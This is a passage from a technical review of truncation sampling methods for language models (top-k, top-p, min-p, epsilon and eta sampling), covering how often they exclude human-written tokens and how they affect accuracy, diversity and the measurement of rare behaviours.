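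Applying the theorem to the smoothing formula shows how much the threshold depends on the assumption of uniformity. With λ = 0.8, the model can underestimate a token by up to 20%, so the guaranteed threshold is 0.2. This covers the worst case, in which all the misplaced probability is on one bad token. If the same 20% is spread evenly over 50,000 tokens, a threshold of 0.000004 is enough. Commonly used cutoffs are far too low for the guarantee and far higher than uniform smoothing requires. We can't tell from either theory whether these cutoffs mask mostly errors, because that depends on where a real model's misplaced probability goes.

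### The softmax bottleneck

Finlayson and colleagues suggest that some of the misplaced probability goes to tokens that resemble likely ones. At its last step, a network multiplies the hidden state, a list of d numbers, by a fixed matrix to get one logit for each token. In GPT-2 XL, d is 1,600 and the vocabulary has 50,257 tokens, so the model cannot set each logit independently. A table of the model's log-probabilities, with a row for each token and a column for each context, therefore has a rank of at most d + 1. The rank is the number of independent columns from which all the others can be built. This limit, called the softmax bottleneck, means that if the same table for human language has a higher rank, the model cannot match it exactly, however long it is trained.

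GPT-2's distribution after the word "Taylor" shows what such errors might look like. "Swift" has a probability of 0.43. The fragment "Sw" has a probability of 0.0022, which Finlayson and colleagues think is probably a side effect of its similarity to "Swift" in the matrix. The surnames "Hanson" and "Wood" have probabilities of 0.0017 and 0.0016, so any threshold that removes the fragment also removes them. The theorem guarantees that a high enough threshold discards all the bad tokens, but not that it keeps good tokens with small probabilities.

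Finlayson and colleagues propose using the matrix itself. Their sampler keeps a token only if every distribution that could have led to the model's output gives that token some probability. After "Taylor", the sampler removes "Sw" and keeps "Hanson". The full calculation took more than a minute for each token checked, and a simplified version took about a second. In pilot tests on GPT-2 models, no sampling method was consistently best across model sizes.

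Later work casts doubt on how much the bottleneck explains. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) compares models' predictions with how often each token follows a given context in the training data. A table with the rank limit of a 2.8-billion-parameter model could fit those frequencies far more closely than even the largest trained models did, so the limit does not explain why the models fit no better. The result covers one sample of contexts and might not hold for a much larger one. *Lost in Backpropagation* (2026) accepts the rank limit but notes that a model can still give the right token the highest probability, and argues that the output layer also hampers training. The bottleneck is a proven constraint, but its share of the errors in the tail is uncertain. The threshold theorem doesn't depend on the bottleneck, because it takes δ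 as given, whatever the cause.

### What a controlled test found in the tail

The true probability of an English sentence is unknown, so nobody can directly check which of a model's small probabilities are wrong. LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022), in *Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*, avoided this problem by building a language with known probabilities. They trained a GPT-2-medium network from scratch on 1.5 million sentences of web text and treated its output, sampled at temperature 0.85, as the language to be learned. They then trained new models on one million sentences of that output and compared their probabilities with the exact ones for another 500,000 sentences.

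The new models gave most of these sentences too little probability, and the shortfall was worse for rarer sentences. With more data (30 million training sentences), the errors shrank and then levelled off. The pattern also appeared when the researchers started from pretrained models, and when they sampled the artificial language at temperature one.

To find where the missing probability went, LeBrun and colleagues randomly swapped, deleted, inserted or substituted tokens in the test sentences, up to 30 times per sentence, and scored the resulting 15 million strings. As the edits accumulated, the model went from underestimating the strings' probability to overestimating it. The probability missing from rare but well-formed sentences had gone to malformed ones, not to common sentences.

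This result partly supports the smoothing theory, and LeBrun and colleagues conclude that models spread probability too evenly. But under the smoothing formula, a real token keeps at least the fraction λ of its true probability, and the rarest tokens lose the smallest proportion because the uniform part makes up more of their total. In the experiment, the rarest sentences lost the most. Length alone doesn't explain this, since the errors on long sentences were larger than expected from the average error per token. The theory could still be right if λ is lower in the contexts that lead to rare sentences.

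Masking the tail removes malformed text that the model produces too often, but also well-formed text that it already produces too rarely. Suppose that people choose one of the 500 less common teachers' names 45% of the time and the model does so 40% of the time. A cutoff of 0.001 lowers the model's figure to zero, so sampling with the cutoff reflects both human language and the model less accurately than sampling without it.

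The experiment is limited because it measured whole sentences, and a sentence can be rare without containing any token below a given cutoff. LeBrun and colleagues also warn that their artificial language is probably less structured than a natural one, although it should have been easy to learn because most of the new models had the same design as the model that generated it.

### Errors that build up over long outputs

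The best argument for truncation may be the effect a bad token has on the text that follows. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (Cao, Valiant and Liang, 2025) compares the entropy of a model's own output, averaged per token, with the model's log loss on human text, which is the average of −log p over the tokens that people wrote. The model is entropy calibrated if the two are equal, which means it is as uncertain when generating text as its performance on human text warrants.

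The experiments used four families of open models, with up to 72 billion parameters, on Wikipedia passages, stories and solutions to programming problems. Each model continued 5,000 examples for up to 1,024 tokens. As the text got longer, log loss on the human text stayed level or fell slightly, but the entropy of the models' own text kept rising. Text with very high entropy was incoherent, and text with very low entropy was repetitive or copied from the training data.

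Cao and colleagues explain the rise with a deliberately simple picture. A model occasionally emits a token that it saw only once in training, cannot continue sensibly from it, and stays off course. Because human language has so many rare words and ideas, more training data always brings new items that appear only once, so the problem shrinks slowly. Their measurements fit this. For the two kinds of prose, calibration error fell roughly as model size to the power −0.05, and for code as size to the power −0.3. A model a hundred times larger would have about 20% less error on prose and 75% less on code. (Newer model families improved faster on prose, with an exponent of about −0.13.)

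Truncation stops many of these derailments by masking the tokens that start them. It also reduces diversity, which Cao and colleagues measure by log loss on human text. A model that covers more of what people write has a lower loss. They tested lower temperatures and instruction-tuned versions of the models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. Both generally reduced entropy and raised log loss. A hard cutoff does worse on this measure than either, because the loss becomes infinite if the human text contains even one masked token, and Garcés Arias and colleagues found that people do write such tokens.

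The trade-off may be avoidable. Cao and colleagues prove that a sampler could in principle correct the entropy without raising log loss, if it could predict the entropy of the text that would follow each candidate token. Such a sampler would lower the probability of tokens that lead to confused text, but not of unusual, harmless words. The procedure takes too much computation to use, but it shows that a token's own probability is only a proxy for whether the token leads to confused text.

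The case for truncation also weakens for many current models. Cao and colleagues found that instruction tuning left the largest models with too little entropy, although the effect varied between families. Truncating such a model usually makes its calibration worse. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* (2026) reports that on models that keep their accuracy as the temperature rises, no truncation rule was more accurate than plain sampling at temperatures of 0.7 or 1.0. This held on both GSM8K, the school mathematics problems on which truncation helped Mistral 7B, and MMLU-Pro, a harder test of knowledge and reasoning. On fragile models, which lose accuracy as the temperature rises, every truncation rule helped at a temperature of 1.3. These tests have definite answers, so the results don't rule out a slow loss of coherence in long stories.

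### Three targets of measurement

All of these arguments concern whether p or a truncated version of it is closer to human language. That is the right question for someone who wants to generate good text or estimate how people write, but even then the answer depends on an assumption from outside the model. *Foundations of Top-k Decoding For Language Models* (Noarov, Mallick and colleagues, 2026) derives top-k by finding the distribution closest to the model's, with a fixed penalty for every token that keeps some probability. Without the penalty, the solution is the model's own distribution. The penalty encodes the assumption that only a few tokens are truly possible, which the model's probabilities alone cannot confirm.

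A researcher who samples a model many times may have one of three distributions in mind.

| Target | Example of a question | What to sample from | How to treat a nonsense token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human language, p* | How would people continue this story? | The best available estimate of p*, which may be truncated | As an error |
| The model, p | How often does this model comply with a dangerous request? | The model at temperature one, without truncation | As a real output |
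| A deployed product | How often will users of this service see a compliant reply? | The product's own sampler, with its actual settings | As a real output if that sampler can produce it |

For a study of the model, it doesn't matter whether the masked tokens are mistakes. Finlayson and colleagues show GPT-2's probabilities for the next token after a list of countries and capitals that ends "The capital of Ghana is". The first token of "Accra" has a probability of about 0.99, "Ab" has 0.0068, and "Kum", presumably the start of the city of Kumasi, has 0.00067. "Kum" is a wrong answer, but a researcher who wants to know how often GPT-2 names the wrong capital has to count it, and a cutoff of 0.0009 would set its probability to zero. A nonsensical token that the model produces once in 2,000 tries is also part of the model's behaviour, and so is whatever the model writes next.

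Researchers who care only about coherent replies can sample from p, judge each reply for coherence, and report the fraction of all samples that were both coherent and compliant. A cutoff is a poor substitute for that judgement because it removes sensible tokens as well as senseless ones.

The standard of human language is also hard to apply to many of the behaviours that researchers study. Finlayson and colleagues concede that it is not entirely clear what the "true" distribution of natural language means, and they use internet text as a stand-in. But an assistant trained to refuse certain requests is no longer simply an imitation of internet text. There is no obvious p* for how often it should refuse, so it is unclear what it would mean for truncation to bring its refusal rate closer to the truth.

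Truncation can be the right choice for a study of a product. Noarov and colleagues write that many popular models, including the GPT series, Gemini and Claude, apply top-k, top-p or similar rules by default or offer them as an option. If a service always masks the only token that leads to a harmful reply, its users will never see that reply, and an estimate from untruncated samples would be too high. The study has to use the service's rule and settings, because a different cutoff would measure a sampler the service doesn't use. Its results hold only while those settings stay in place. If the developer publishes the model's weights, anyone who downloads them can turn off the cutoff, and the probability of the harmful reply returns to its value under p.

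## How often cutoffs exclude words that people wrote

If the tokens below a cutoff were mostly mistakes, people would rarely write them. Researchers can check this on existing text, without generating anything. They run a model on a human-written passage, apply the truncation rule to the next-token distribution at each position, and note whether the kept set contains the token the writer used. Each distribution is conditioned on the writer's preceding words rather than the model's own predictions, a procedure called teacher forcing.

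The exclusion rate is the fraction of a passage's T tokens that fall outside their kept sets:

R = (1/T) · Σₜ 1[xₜ is not in Aₜ]

Here xₜ is the writer's token at position t, Aₜ is the kept set at that position, and 1[…] is one if the bracketed statement is true and zero otherwise. A 250-token passage with ten exclusions has an exclusion rate of 4%.

### Five models and three kinds of text

Garcés Arias and colleagues measured how often cutoffs excluded the words people wrote in 1,947 passages of fiction, 1,314 Wikipedia articles and 2,000 news reports, all in English and at most 256 tokens long. They used GPT2-XL, Qwen2-7B, Mistral-7B-v0.3, Llama-3-8B and Falcon2-11B. All five are base models, trained to predict text but not to follow instructions.

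Writers mostly used tokens to which the models gave high probability. The writer's token was the model's most probable one about half of the time, and among the five most probable about three quarters of the time. But between 4% and 7% of tokens, depending on the kind of text, ranked below 100th. The table gives averages over the five models.

| Rule | Kept mass | Tokens kept on average | Human tokens excluded |
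|---|---|---|---|
| ε = 0.0003 | 0.96 | 91 | 4.2% |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 0.96 | 211 | 4.7% |
| η-sampling, ε = 0.0009 | 0.95 | 89 | 5.3% |
| ε = 0.0009 | 0.94 | 44 | 6.7% |
| η-sampling, ε = 0.002 | 0.94 | 66 | 6.8% |
| Top-k, k = 50 | 0.92 | 50 | 8.1% |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 0.92 | 86 | 8.8% |
| Top-k, k = 10 | 0.82 | 10 | 18.8% |
| Top-p, p = 0.6 | 0.72 | 7 | 29.6% |

The mildest cutoff here excludes about one in 24 human-written tokens. The share of passages it makes impossible to sample also depends on how the excluded tokens cluster.

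The kind of text affects top-k and top-p differently. In a separate analysis with slightly lower rates overall, top-k at 10 excluded 20.4% of tokens in Wikipedia articles and 15.7% in news. Top-p at 0.9 excluded more in news (8.7%) than in Wikipedia articles (7.9%) or fiction (7.4%). News was also the most predictable of the three, and top-p probably excluded more of it because the rule keeps the fewest tokens when a model is nearly certain.

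The rates may underestimate how often cutoffs exclude words in text that a model has never seen, since the fiction and the Wikipedia articles were probably in the models' training data. Garcés Arias and colleagues also tested a news passage about events of January 2026, which happened after all the models they evaluated had been trained. Top-k at 10 excluded 24.6% of its tokens under GPT2-XL and 14.8% under Qwen2-7B. These rates are similar to the average for news, but a single passage is weak evidence.

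### Why exclusion tracks the lost probability

In every row of the table, the exclusion rate is close to one minus the kept mass. We would expect this if people chose tokens about as often as the models predict, because the chance that the writer's token falls outside the kept set would then be the total probability of the masked tokens, 1 − Z.

At ε = 0.0003, the models gave about 4% of their probability to masked tokens, and people chose masked tokens 4.2% of the time. This match bears on whether masked tokens are errors. If a fifth of the models' probability came from uniform smoothing, the example value Hewitt and colleagues use, masked tokens would have held about 23%. Either these models do very little uniform smoothing on ordinary prose, or other errors happen to cancel it.

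However, this agreement covers only the tail's total probability. A model could get that total right and still give too much probability to a meaningless fragment and too little to a real surname. Garcés Arias and colleagues caution that the match does not show that the models are well calibrated. Teacher forcing also gives the model only sensible text as context, so it can't show what the tail looks like after the model's own output has gone wrong.

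*Conformal Nucleus Sampling* (Ravfogel, Goldberg and Goldberger, 2023) tested models of up to 30 billion parameters from the open OPT family on 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. If the models were calibrated, the set of tokens kept by top-p at 0.9 would contain the writer's token at least 90% of the time. It did so less often, and larger models were slightly worse. Grouped by entropy, the positions where the models were most certain showed the greatest overconfidence. For example, the models tended to concentrate their probability on a few function words (such as "of" and "the") when writers used a wider range. At such positions, a cutoff excludes more human tokens than the kept probability mass suggests.

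### Why a fixed cutoff needs fewer tokens

A cutoff of 0.0003 and top-p at 0.9 keep about the same number of tokens on average, but top-p excludes twice as many of the tokens that people wrote. The comparison also holds within each model, which matters because the number of tokens kept depends on how a model divides text into tokens. For all five models, Garcés Arias and colleagues found settings of ε-sampling and η-sampling that kept fewer tokens on average than top-p at 0.9 and excluded 23% to 38% fewer of the tokens that people wrote.

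For a given average number of kept tokens, a fixed probability cutoff has the highest possible average kept mass. Suppose a rule keeps a token with a probability of 0.0001 at one position and masks a token with a probability of 0.002 at another. Swapping them leaves the number of kept tokens unchanged and adds 0.0019 to the total kept mass. Such swaps remain possible until every kept token, at any position, is at least as likely as every masked one, and a rule with that property is a fixed cutoff. This largely explains the fixed cutoff's low exclusion rate, because the rate falls as the kept mass rises.

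Top-p is far from this optimum because it keeps very unlikely tokens where the distribution is flat and masks much likelier ones where one token has nearly all the probability. η-sampling has a milder form of the same problem, so it does slightly worse than a fixed cutoff that keeps about the same number of tokens. It excludes 5.3% of the words people wrote while keeping 89 tokens, and the fixed cutoff excludes 4.2% while keeping 91.

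Garcés Arias and colleagues instead argue that the fixed cutoff keeps more tokens where the distribution is flat. But top-p does this too, often to a greater extent, so this can't be the whole explanation.

The number of kept tokens matters little to someone measuring a model, because sampling from 211 tokens is no harder than sampling from 91. At the same kept mass, 0.96, top-p excludes 4.7% of human-written tokens, only slightly more than the fixed cutoff's 4.2%. These averages also give little weight to the rare positions where a fixed cutoff does the most damage, such as the choice among 530 teachers' names.

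### Content words and function words

Some words are much more likely to be excluded than others. Garcés Arias and colleagues studied this with three smaller GPT-2 models and 600 passages, using software to label each token with its word's part of speech. At k = 10, top-k excluded 42.4% of the tokens in content words (nouns, verbs, adjectives, adverbs, names and numerals) and 12.0% of those in function words. For every combination of model and kind of text, the exclusion rate for content words was between 3.3 and 3.8 times the rate for function words.

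Among content words, the cutoff excluded adverbs most often (54.5%), followed by verbs and adjectives (about 52% each) and nouns and proper nouns (about 35% each). With the looser cutoff of k = 50, the rates fell to 24.4% for content words and 2.7% for function words.

These levels come from old, small models, and top-k already excluded fewer content words with the largest of the three than with the smallest. The figures for a fixed cutoff could also differ from those for top-k. The higher exclusion rate for content words still matters for evaluations, because these words usually determine which person an answer names or which action it recommends. An average exclusion rate includes many function words that make no such difference, so it can understate how often a cutoff removes the choice a researcher wants to study.

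Teacher forcing is also limited because it records only one continuation at each position, when the writer may have had many acceptable alternatives. Zhou, Keuper and Fritz (2024), in *Balancing Diversity and Risk in LLM Sampling*, addressed this by arranging sentences from about 6.5 million Wikipedia articles in a tree. For a given sentence opening, the tree lists every word that followed it somewhere in the collection. They compared the set of tokens a truncation rule keeps with the smallest set it would need to keep to cover all these words. If covering them takes 200 tokens, a rule that keeps 50 has a recall of 0.25. A rule that keeps 300 has full recall and a "risk" of 0.5, because its set is 50% larger than necessary.

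For GPT2-XL, the setting needed for full coverage varied widely between openings, so no single k, p or threshold suited them all. The method counts tokens and ignores their probabilities, so it is a poor measure of how much probability mass a cutoff removes. Zhou and colleagues also removed sentences with words missing from a standard word list, which contains no proper names, so their tree leaves out many of the positions where a fixed cutoff removes the most.

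### Whether less exclusion makes text harder to detect

If truncation removes words that people use, machine-generated text should differ detectably from human text, and a milder rule should reduce the difference. Garcés Arias and colleagues tested this with GPT2-XL and Qwen2-7B. Each model continued all 5,261 prompts under ε-sampling, η-sampling, top-p at 0.9 and one other rule. Simple classifiers then tried to tell the continuations from human text, using only how predictable and how repetitive the text was. The score was AUC, the probability that a classifier ranks a random machine text as more machine-like than a random human one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect detection gives 1.

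For Qwen2-7B, settings that excluded fewer human tokens always had a lower AUC, as expected, and a cutoff of 0.0003 reduced it by 0.14 to 0.16 compared with top-p. For GPT2-XL, the same cutoff reduced the exclusion rate from 9.2% to 6.1%, but the AUC rose by 0.01 with one classifier and fell by 0.11 with another. A cutoff of 0.0009 excluded only slightly more human tokens than top-p, yet it raised the AUC by almost 0.08 with both classifiers.

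One possible reason for the mixed result is that a milder rule also admits more bad tokens. A weak model may go off course after drawing one, and incoherent text is easy to detect too. The experiment covers only two models and did not assess the quality of the text. (The study's main benchmark, with 1.8 million generated texts, is less useful for this question because it inherited extra truncation from the software's default settings.)

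Sampling without truncation excludes no words, however good or bad its text is, so a low exclusion rate is not a sign of good writing either.

### Post-trained models

Most models that researchers now evaluate have had post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and usually concentrates their probability on fewer tokens. Yang, Li and Holtzman (2025), in *LLM Probability Concentration*, measured this with the branching factor, the number of equally likely options that would give the same average entropy per token. Post-training typically reduced it by a factor of two to five, and at the start of a reply it could fall from 12 to 1.2. Yang and colleagues conclude that truncation has very few candidates to remove in such models. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, also found that fine-tuning generally reduces uncertainty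 per token, but how much depends heavily on the task.

The same ε therefore probably removes less probability from a post-trained model at a typical step. It is hard to infer how much less from the branching factor, because the branching factor is not very sensitive to the tail. Suppose one token has a probability of 0.98 and 200 others have 0.0001 each. The branching factor is 1.23, and a cutoff of 0.0003 removes 2% of the probability. Two tokens with probabilities of 0.947 and 0.053 give the same branching factor, but the cutoff removes nothing. Yang and colleagues also sampled with top-p at 0.9 and calculated entropy after truncation, so their figures leave out most of the tail.

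Khanbayov and Kurban provide more direct evidence by measuring kept mass with teacher forcing on correct solutions to school mathematics problems. For Qwen3-1.7B, a small post-trained model, the average kept mass was at least 0.72 for min-p and 0.80 for η-sampling, even at the strictest settings. They also compared two common rules, min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95, on a small reasoning model's own solutions to competition problems. The logarithms of the two kept masses differed by about 0.016 per token on average, so the stricter rule at each step must have removed an average of roughly 1.5% of the probability or more. That is enough to matter over a long solution. Neither result gives the kept mass for a fixed cutoff of 0.0003 or 0.0009.

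The method of post-training also makes a difference. *Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* reports that the instruction-tuned Llama-3.1-8B lost 8 points of accuracy on MMLU-Pro when the temperature rose from 0.7 to 1.0, which suggests that its tail still had considerable influence. Hermes-3-8B, which has the same base model but different post-training, lost 19 points between temperatures of 0.7 and 1.3, half as many as Llama-3.1-8B.

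Human text is a less reliable guide to how much probability a cutoff removes from a post-trained model than from a base model. Suppose people use one word 90% of the time at some position and each of 100 others 0.1% of the time. A cutoff of 0.09% removes nothing from a base model that matches these frequencies. If post-training raises the first word to 99% and lowers the others to 0.01% each, the same cutoff removes only 1% of the model's probability but excludes 10% of the words people choose. The exclusion rate is no longer close to one minus the kept mass, because the model no longer matches human writing. To find out how much a cutoff changes such a model's behaviour, researchers have to measure the kept mass along the model's own outputs.

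## Experiments that compare truncated and untruncated sampling

Exclusion rates describe how a truncation rule treats human-written text. To measure how much a rule changes a model's own output, researchers generate answers under several rules and compare them. In most of these experiments, the texts differ a great deal, but accuracy on questions with one right answer hardly changes.

### Two samplers and one sorted list

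Most truncation rules keep the most probable tokens, so at any one step the larger of two kept sets contains the smaller. Khanbayov and Kurban call such rules nested. If nested rule A keeps fewer tokens than nested rule B at some step, A's distribution is B's distribution conditional on A's kept set. The total variation distance between them is 1 − Z_A/Z_B, where Z_A and Z_B are the total probabilities the model assigns to A's and B's kept sets.

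In the earlier pets example, min-p at 0.1 keeps a probability mass of 0.89 and top-p at 0.9 keeps 0.93. The distance between the two resulting distributions is 1 − 0.89/0.93, or 0.043, which is also the probability that top-p draws "parrot", the only token that top-p keeps and min-p masks.

A few rules don't always remove the least likely tokens first. Locally typical sampling keeps the tokens whose −log p is closest to the entropy of the distribution. With three tokens at 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, it can drop the most likely token and keep the other two. At a common setting, it dropped the most likely token at 8.8% of the steps that Khanbayov and Kurban recorded.

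Two truncated samplers can also share random draws if their kept sets are nested. The sampler with the larger kept set draws each token, and the texts diverge the first time the other sampler masks the token drawn. Unlike in a comparison with untruncated sampling, either sampler can have the smaller kept set. If the probabilities were 0.60, 0.33 and 0.07, top-p at 0.9 would keep two tokens and min-p at 0.1 would keep all three, whereas in the pet example min-p kept fewer tokens than top-p.

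Let rₜ be the smaller kept mass at step t divided by the larger. The probability that the two texts differ within T tokens is

S = 1 − E[r₁ · r₂ · … · r_T]

where the average runs over texts generated by using the narrower rule at every step. For any outcome scored between 0 and 1, the two samplers' average scores differ by at most S. If one of the samplers doesn't truncate, its kept mass is always 1, and S equals the lost mass L.

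S equals the total variation distance between the samplers' whole outputs only if the two rules never swap which is narrower within a text that both can produce. Suppose A gives the two tokens of a text probabilities of 0.4 and 0.5, and B gives them 0.5 and 0.4. Each sampler produces the text with probability 0.20, but under the shared draws they produce it together with probability only 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. S is then an upper limit that is larger than the true distance. Two settings of top-k never swap, and neither do a truncated and an untruncated sampler, but different rules often do. Khanbayov and Kurban adjusted three pairs of rules to have similar average kept masses and ran them on Qwen3-8B for up to 1,024 tokens. The rules swapped at least once in 99.8%, 99.6% and 37% of the texts.

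### Different texts, similar accuracy

In their main experiment, Khanbayov and Kurban tested six open models, the largest with about 20 billion parameters, on four mathematics and science benchmarks, all at temperature one. They compared 39 settings: six values for each of six truncation rules, one setting for each of two other rules, and plain sampling. They first checked the theory on 200 problems from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark. The formula predicted that min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 would produce different texts within 256 tokens 72% of the time. When they ran the two samplers with the same random draws, the texts differed 73% of the time.

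For the whole collection of settings, S was at least 0.998 in every combination of model and benchmark tested. Such high values are less surprising given that the collection ranges from plain sampling to a rule that kept a single token at 99.3% of steps on the Qwen3 models. The bound therefore mostly reflects the difference between random text and nearly deterministic text.

The table compares individual pairs of samplers using Qwen3-1.7B, which answered 200 GSM8K problems five times each with a limit of 256 tokens. The accuracy gap is the first sampler's accuracy minus the second's, in percentage points.

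| Samplers | S | Accuracy gap | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k 10 and top-p 0.70 | 0.992 | −2.3 | −5.2 to 0.6 |
| Min-p 0.01 and min-p 0.30 | 0.992 | 1.3 | −1.5 to 4.1 |
| ε = 0.1 and η-sampling with ε = 0.0003 | 0.989 | 1.3 | −1.5 to 4.1 |
| Min-p 0.05 and top-p 0.95 | 0.710 | 1.7 | 0.0 to 3.4 |
| Top-k 10 and top-k 320 | 0.541 | 0.3 | −0.9 to 1.5 |
| Top-k 10 and top-k 80 | 0.517 | 0.3 | −0.8 to 1.4 |
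| Top-p 0.98 and top-p 0.99 | 0.437 | −0.2 | −1.4 to 1.0 |
| Top-k 80 and top-k 320 | 0.174 | 0.0 | −0.4 to 0.4 |

No accuracy gap is larger than 2.4% of S, the share of pairs whose texts separated, and the confidence intervals extend to only about 5%. Two identical texts get the same score, so the whole gap comes from pairs that separated, and dividing it by S gives the gap among those pairs. For min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95, the ratio is 0.017/0.710, or 0.024, which means that one sampler was right only 2.4 percentage points more often than the other among the pairs that separated. In one example, the two texts separated at the ninth token and both reached the correct answer, 160.

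The comparison between a fixed cutoff of 0.1 and η-sampling comes closest to testing a fixed cutoff against none, because that cutoff is more than a hundred times the top of the usual range and this η-sampler never masks a token with a probability above 0.0003. About 99% of the texts differed between the two methods, but the estimated accuracy gap was 1.3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

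The GSM8K results exaggerate the contrast somewhat because none of the texts ended before the limit, so some pairs separated only after the model had given its answer. The accuracy results also come from one small model. Longer answers give texts more chances to separate. For a small reasoning model on competition problems, S for min-p at 0.05 and top-p at 0.95 had reached 0.9988 after 1,024 tokens.

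### Samples needed to detect a one-point difference

A bound of 0.7 is too loose to show that two samplers have similar accuracy, so researchers have to measure the difference. They need fewer samples if both samplers share the same random draws, because each pair of identical texts contributes zero to the difference. Khanbayov and Kurban compared min-p at 0.05 with top-p at 0.95 on GSM8K and found that sharing draws reduced the variance of the estimated difference by a factor of 3.8, compared with giving both samplers the same problems but independent draws. For two other pairs of samplers, the factor was only 1.3.

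Even with shared draws, detecting a one-point difference between min-p and top-p would take 6,318 problems with one pair of samples each, and GSM8K's test set has only 1,319. If the true difference between the samplers is about the same on every problem, researchers can instead sample each problem repeatedly until they have roughly 6,300 pairs in total. Eight pairs per problem are enough for GSM8K, and 32 are just about enough for GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions. AIME 2025, a mathematics competition with 30 problems, would need about 210 pairs per problem.

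These figures assume that the other benchmarks have the same variance as GSM8K. If the difference between the samplers varies from problem to problem as much as the data allow, a benchmark with fewer than about 73 problems, such as AIME 2025, is too small however many samples are taken. A one-point change in accuracy on a few hundred questions, sampled once each, is therefore weak evidence that truncation made any difference.

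### The re-analysis of min-p

In *Min-p, Max Exaggeration*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and Denisov-Blanch (2025) re-examined Nguyen and colleagues' evidence for min-p, including human ratings of the quality and diversity of generated text. Nguyen and colleagues had collected ratings for min-p, top-p and plain sampling, but left the plain sampling ratings, a third of the data, out of their original analysis. Schaeffer and colleagues compared min-p with each alternative on quality and diversity at temperatures 1, 2 and 3, making 12 tests. Min-p was significantly better in five. After correction for the number of tests, only its advantage in quality over plain sampling at temperature 3 remained significant. At temperature 1, the ratings showed no detectable difference between min-p and plain sampling in quality or diversity.

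Schaeffer and colleagues also ran an experiment on GSM8K with models from the Qwen, Mistral, Llama and Gemma families, which took about 6,000 hours on A100 graphics processors. It covered 31 temperatures from 0 to 3 and six settings for each truncation rule. The best of 20 attempts tends to beat the best of five even when all the settings are equally good, so a method that gets more tuning has an advantage. To remove this advantage, they compared each sampler's best score from an equal number of settings. Min-p was largely indistinguishable from the other samplers. When they repeated the experiment with a different prompt format, min-p did better on two of 12 models.

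This comparison allows each sampler to use its best temperature, so plain sampling can avoid incoherent text by using a low one. Mistral 7B's improvement from 17.5% to 30.9% with min-p at temperature one could therefore be real without appearing in this comparison. Someone choosing a sampler for a product can reasonably lower the temperature instead of truncating. But a researcher who wants to know the model's own distribution has to sample at temperature one, and the best score across temperatures doesn't show how far truncation would shift the estimate there.

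### Accuracy at temperature one

*Temperature Fragility and the Conditional Benefits of Truncation Sampling* compares truncated and untruncated sampling on the same 50 problems from GSM8K and 50 from MMLU-Pro, with at least three answers to each problem from every sampler. One of the truncation rules, top-nσ, keeps tokens whose logits are within n standard deviations of the highest logit. The table gives percentage accuracy on MMLU-Pro at temperature one for five of the models.

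| Model | Plain | Top-p 0.95 | Top-k 40 | Min-p 0.05 | Top-nσ, n = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66.7 | 66.7 | 62.8 | 67.0 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.0 | 61.3 | 61.3 | 59.2 | 58.8 |
| Mistral-7B | 30.2 | 29.5 | 32.3 | 30.7 | 31.5 |
| Hermes-3-8B | 42.7 | 47.3 | 42.0 | 42.0 | 50.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 39.7 | 46.0 | 43.3 | 50.8 | 50.5 |

In the sampler comparison, six models, including Gemma, Qwen3 and Mistral, largely kept their accuracy as the temperature rose. On both benchmarks, truncation changed these models' accuracy at temperature 1.0 by between −3.8 and +2.3 points, but there were too few problems to rule out larger effects. Across temperatures 0.7 and 1.0, the largest observed gain was 3.3 points, and the 95% upper limit on the largest gain was 9.0.

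Llama-3.1-8B is the clearest exception. Min-p raised its score by 11 points, with an interval of 7 to 16, so using min-p to estimate this model's accuracy at temperature one would give a figure that is far too high. In the model's least compressed version, 22% of answers sampled without min-p hit the token limit at temperature one, compared with 11% at 0.7. Min-p probably raises the score by preventing some of these failures, but they are part of the model's behavior when tokens are sampled from its unmodified distribution.

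On GSM8K, the instruction-tuned Mistral-7B-v0.3 scored 30.0% with plain sampling at temperature one and 28.3% with min-p. This experiment did not reproduce the large gain that Nguyen and colleagues reported for Mistral 7B, but the two experiments used different software and numbers of problems, and neither result disproves the other.

None of these accuracy experiments compared a fixed cutoff between 0.0003 and 0.0009 with plain sampling. On human-written text, a cutoff of 0.0003 keeps about as much probability mass on average as top-p at 0.95. It would probably have a similarly small effect on the accuracy of models that stay coherent at temperature one, but that is a guess.

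### Outcomes that accuracy doesn't capture

Truncation tends to have little effect on short-answer accuracy because many different texts lead to the same answer and only the answer counts. A rare behaviour can depend on a single way of reaching it, so truncation can remove it entirely. In the earlier example of the dangerous request, the cutoff lowered the compliance rate from 0.2% to zero. On an accuracy benchmark, truncated and untruncated sampling would appear to agree if their scores differed by 0.2 points, but here that difference is the model's entire compliance rate.

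An average score can also stay the same while results on individual problems change a lot. Suppose a model solves each of two problems half the time without a cutoff, but with one it always solves the first and never the second. Its average accuracy is 50% either way. But if a researcher draws ten samples per problem and counts a problem as solved when at least one sample is correct, the model scores 99.9% without the cutoff and 50% with it.

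This way of scoring, called pass@k for k samples, is common in programming and mathematics. In *The Optimal Decoder is Tilted Temperature*, Papagiannis, Grama and Szpankowski (2026) prove that the best temperature for pass@k does not fall as k grows, if success rates are high and given an assumption about how much more diversity a larger k requires. A test on programming problems showed the same trend. The result concerns temperature, and truncation may behave differently, but it is another reason not to choose a sampler for many attempts by its accuracy on a single attempt.

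Measures of diversity can change a great deal under truncation. Gareev and colleagues used self-BLEU, which measures how much wording a set of generated texts has in common. For Pythia-2.8B, an open base model, the score rose from about 0.0005 with plain sampling to 0.0074 with top-k at 5, a severe setting. That is roughly a 15-fold increase. In the human ratings that Schaeffer and colleagues re-analysed, raters did not notice a difference in diversity between min-p and plain sampling at temperature one. However, they judged samples of three short paragraphs, far too little text to reveal whether rare outputs had disappeared.

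### How unevenly rescaling changes whole texts

The probability of one particular text is even more sensitive to truncation. Truncation divides the probability of each text it can still produce by that text's weight W, the product of the probability masses kept at each step. For two such texts y and z, it therefore multiplies the ratio of y's probability to z's by W(z)/W(y).

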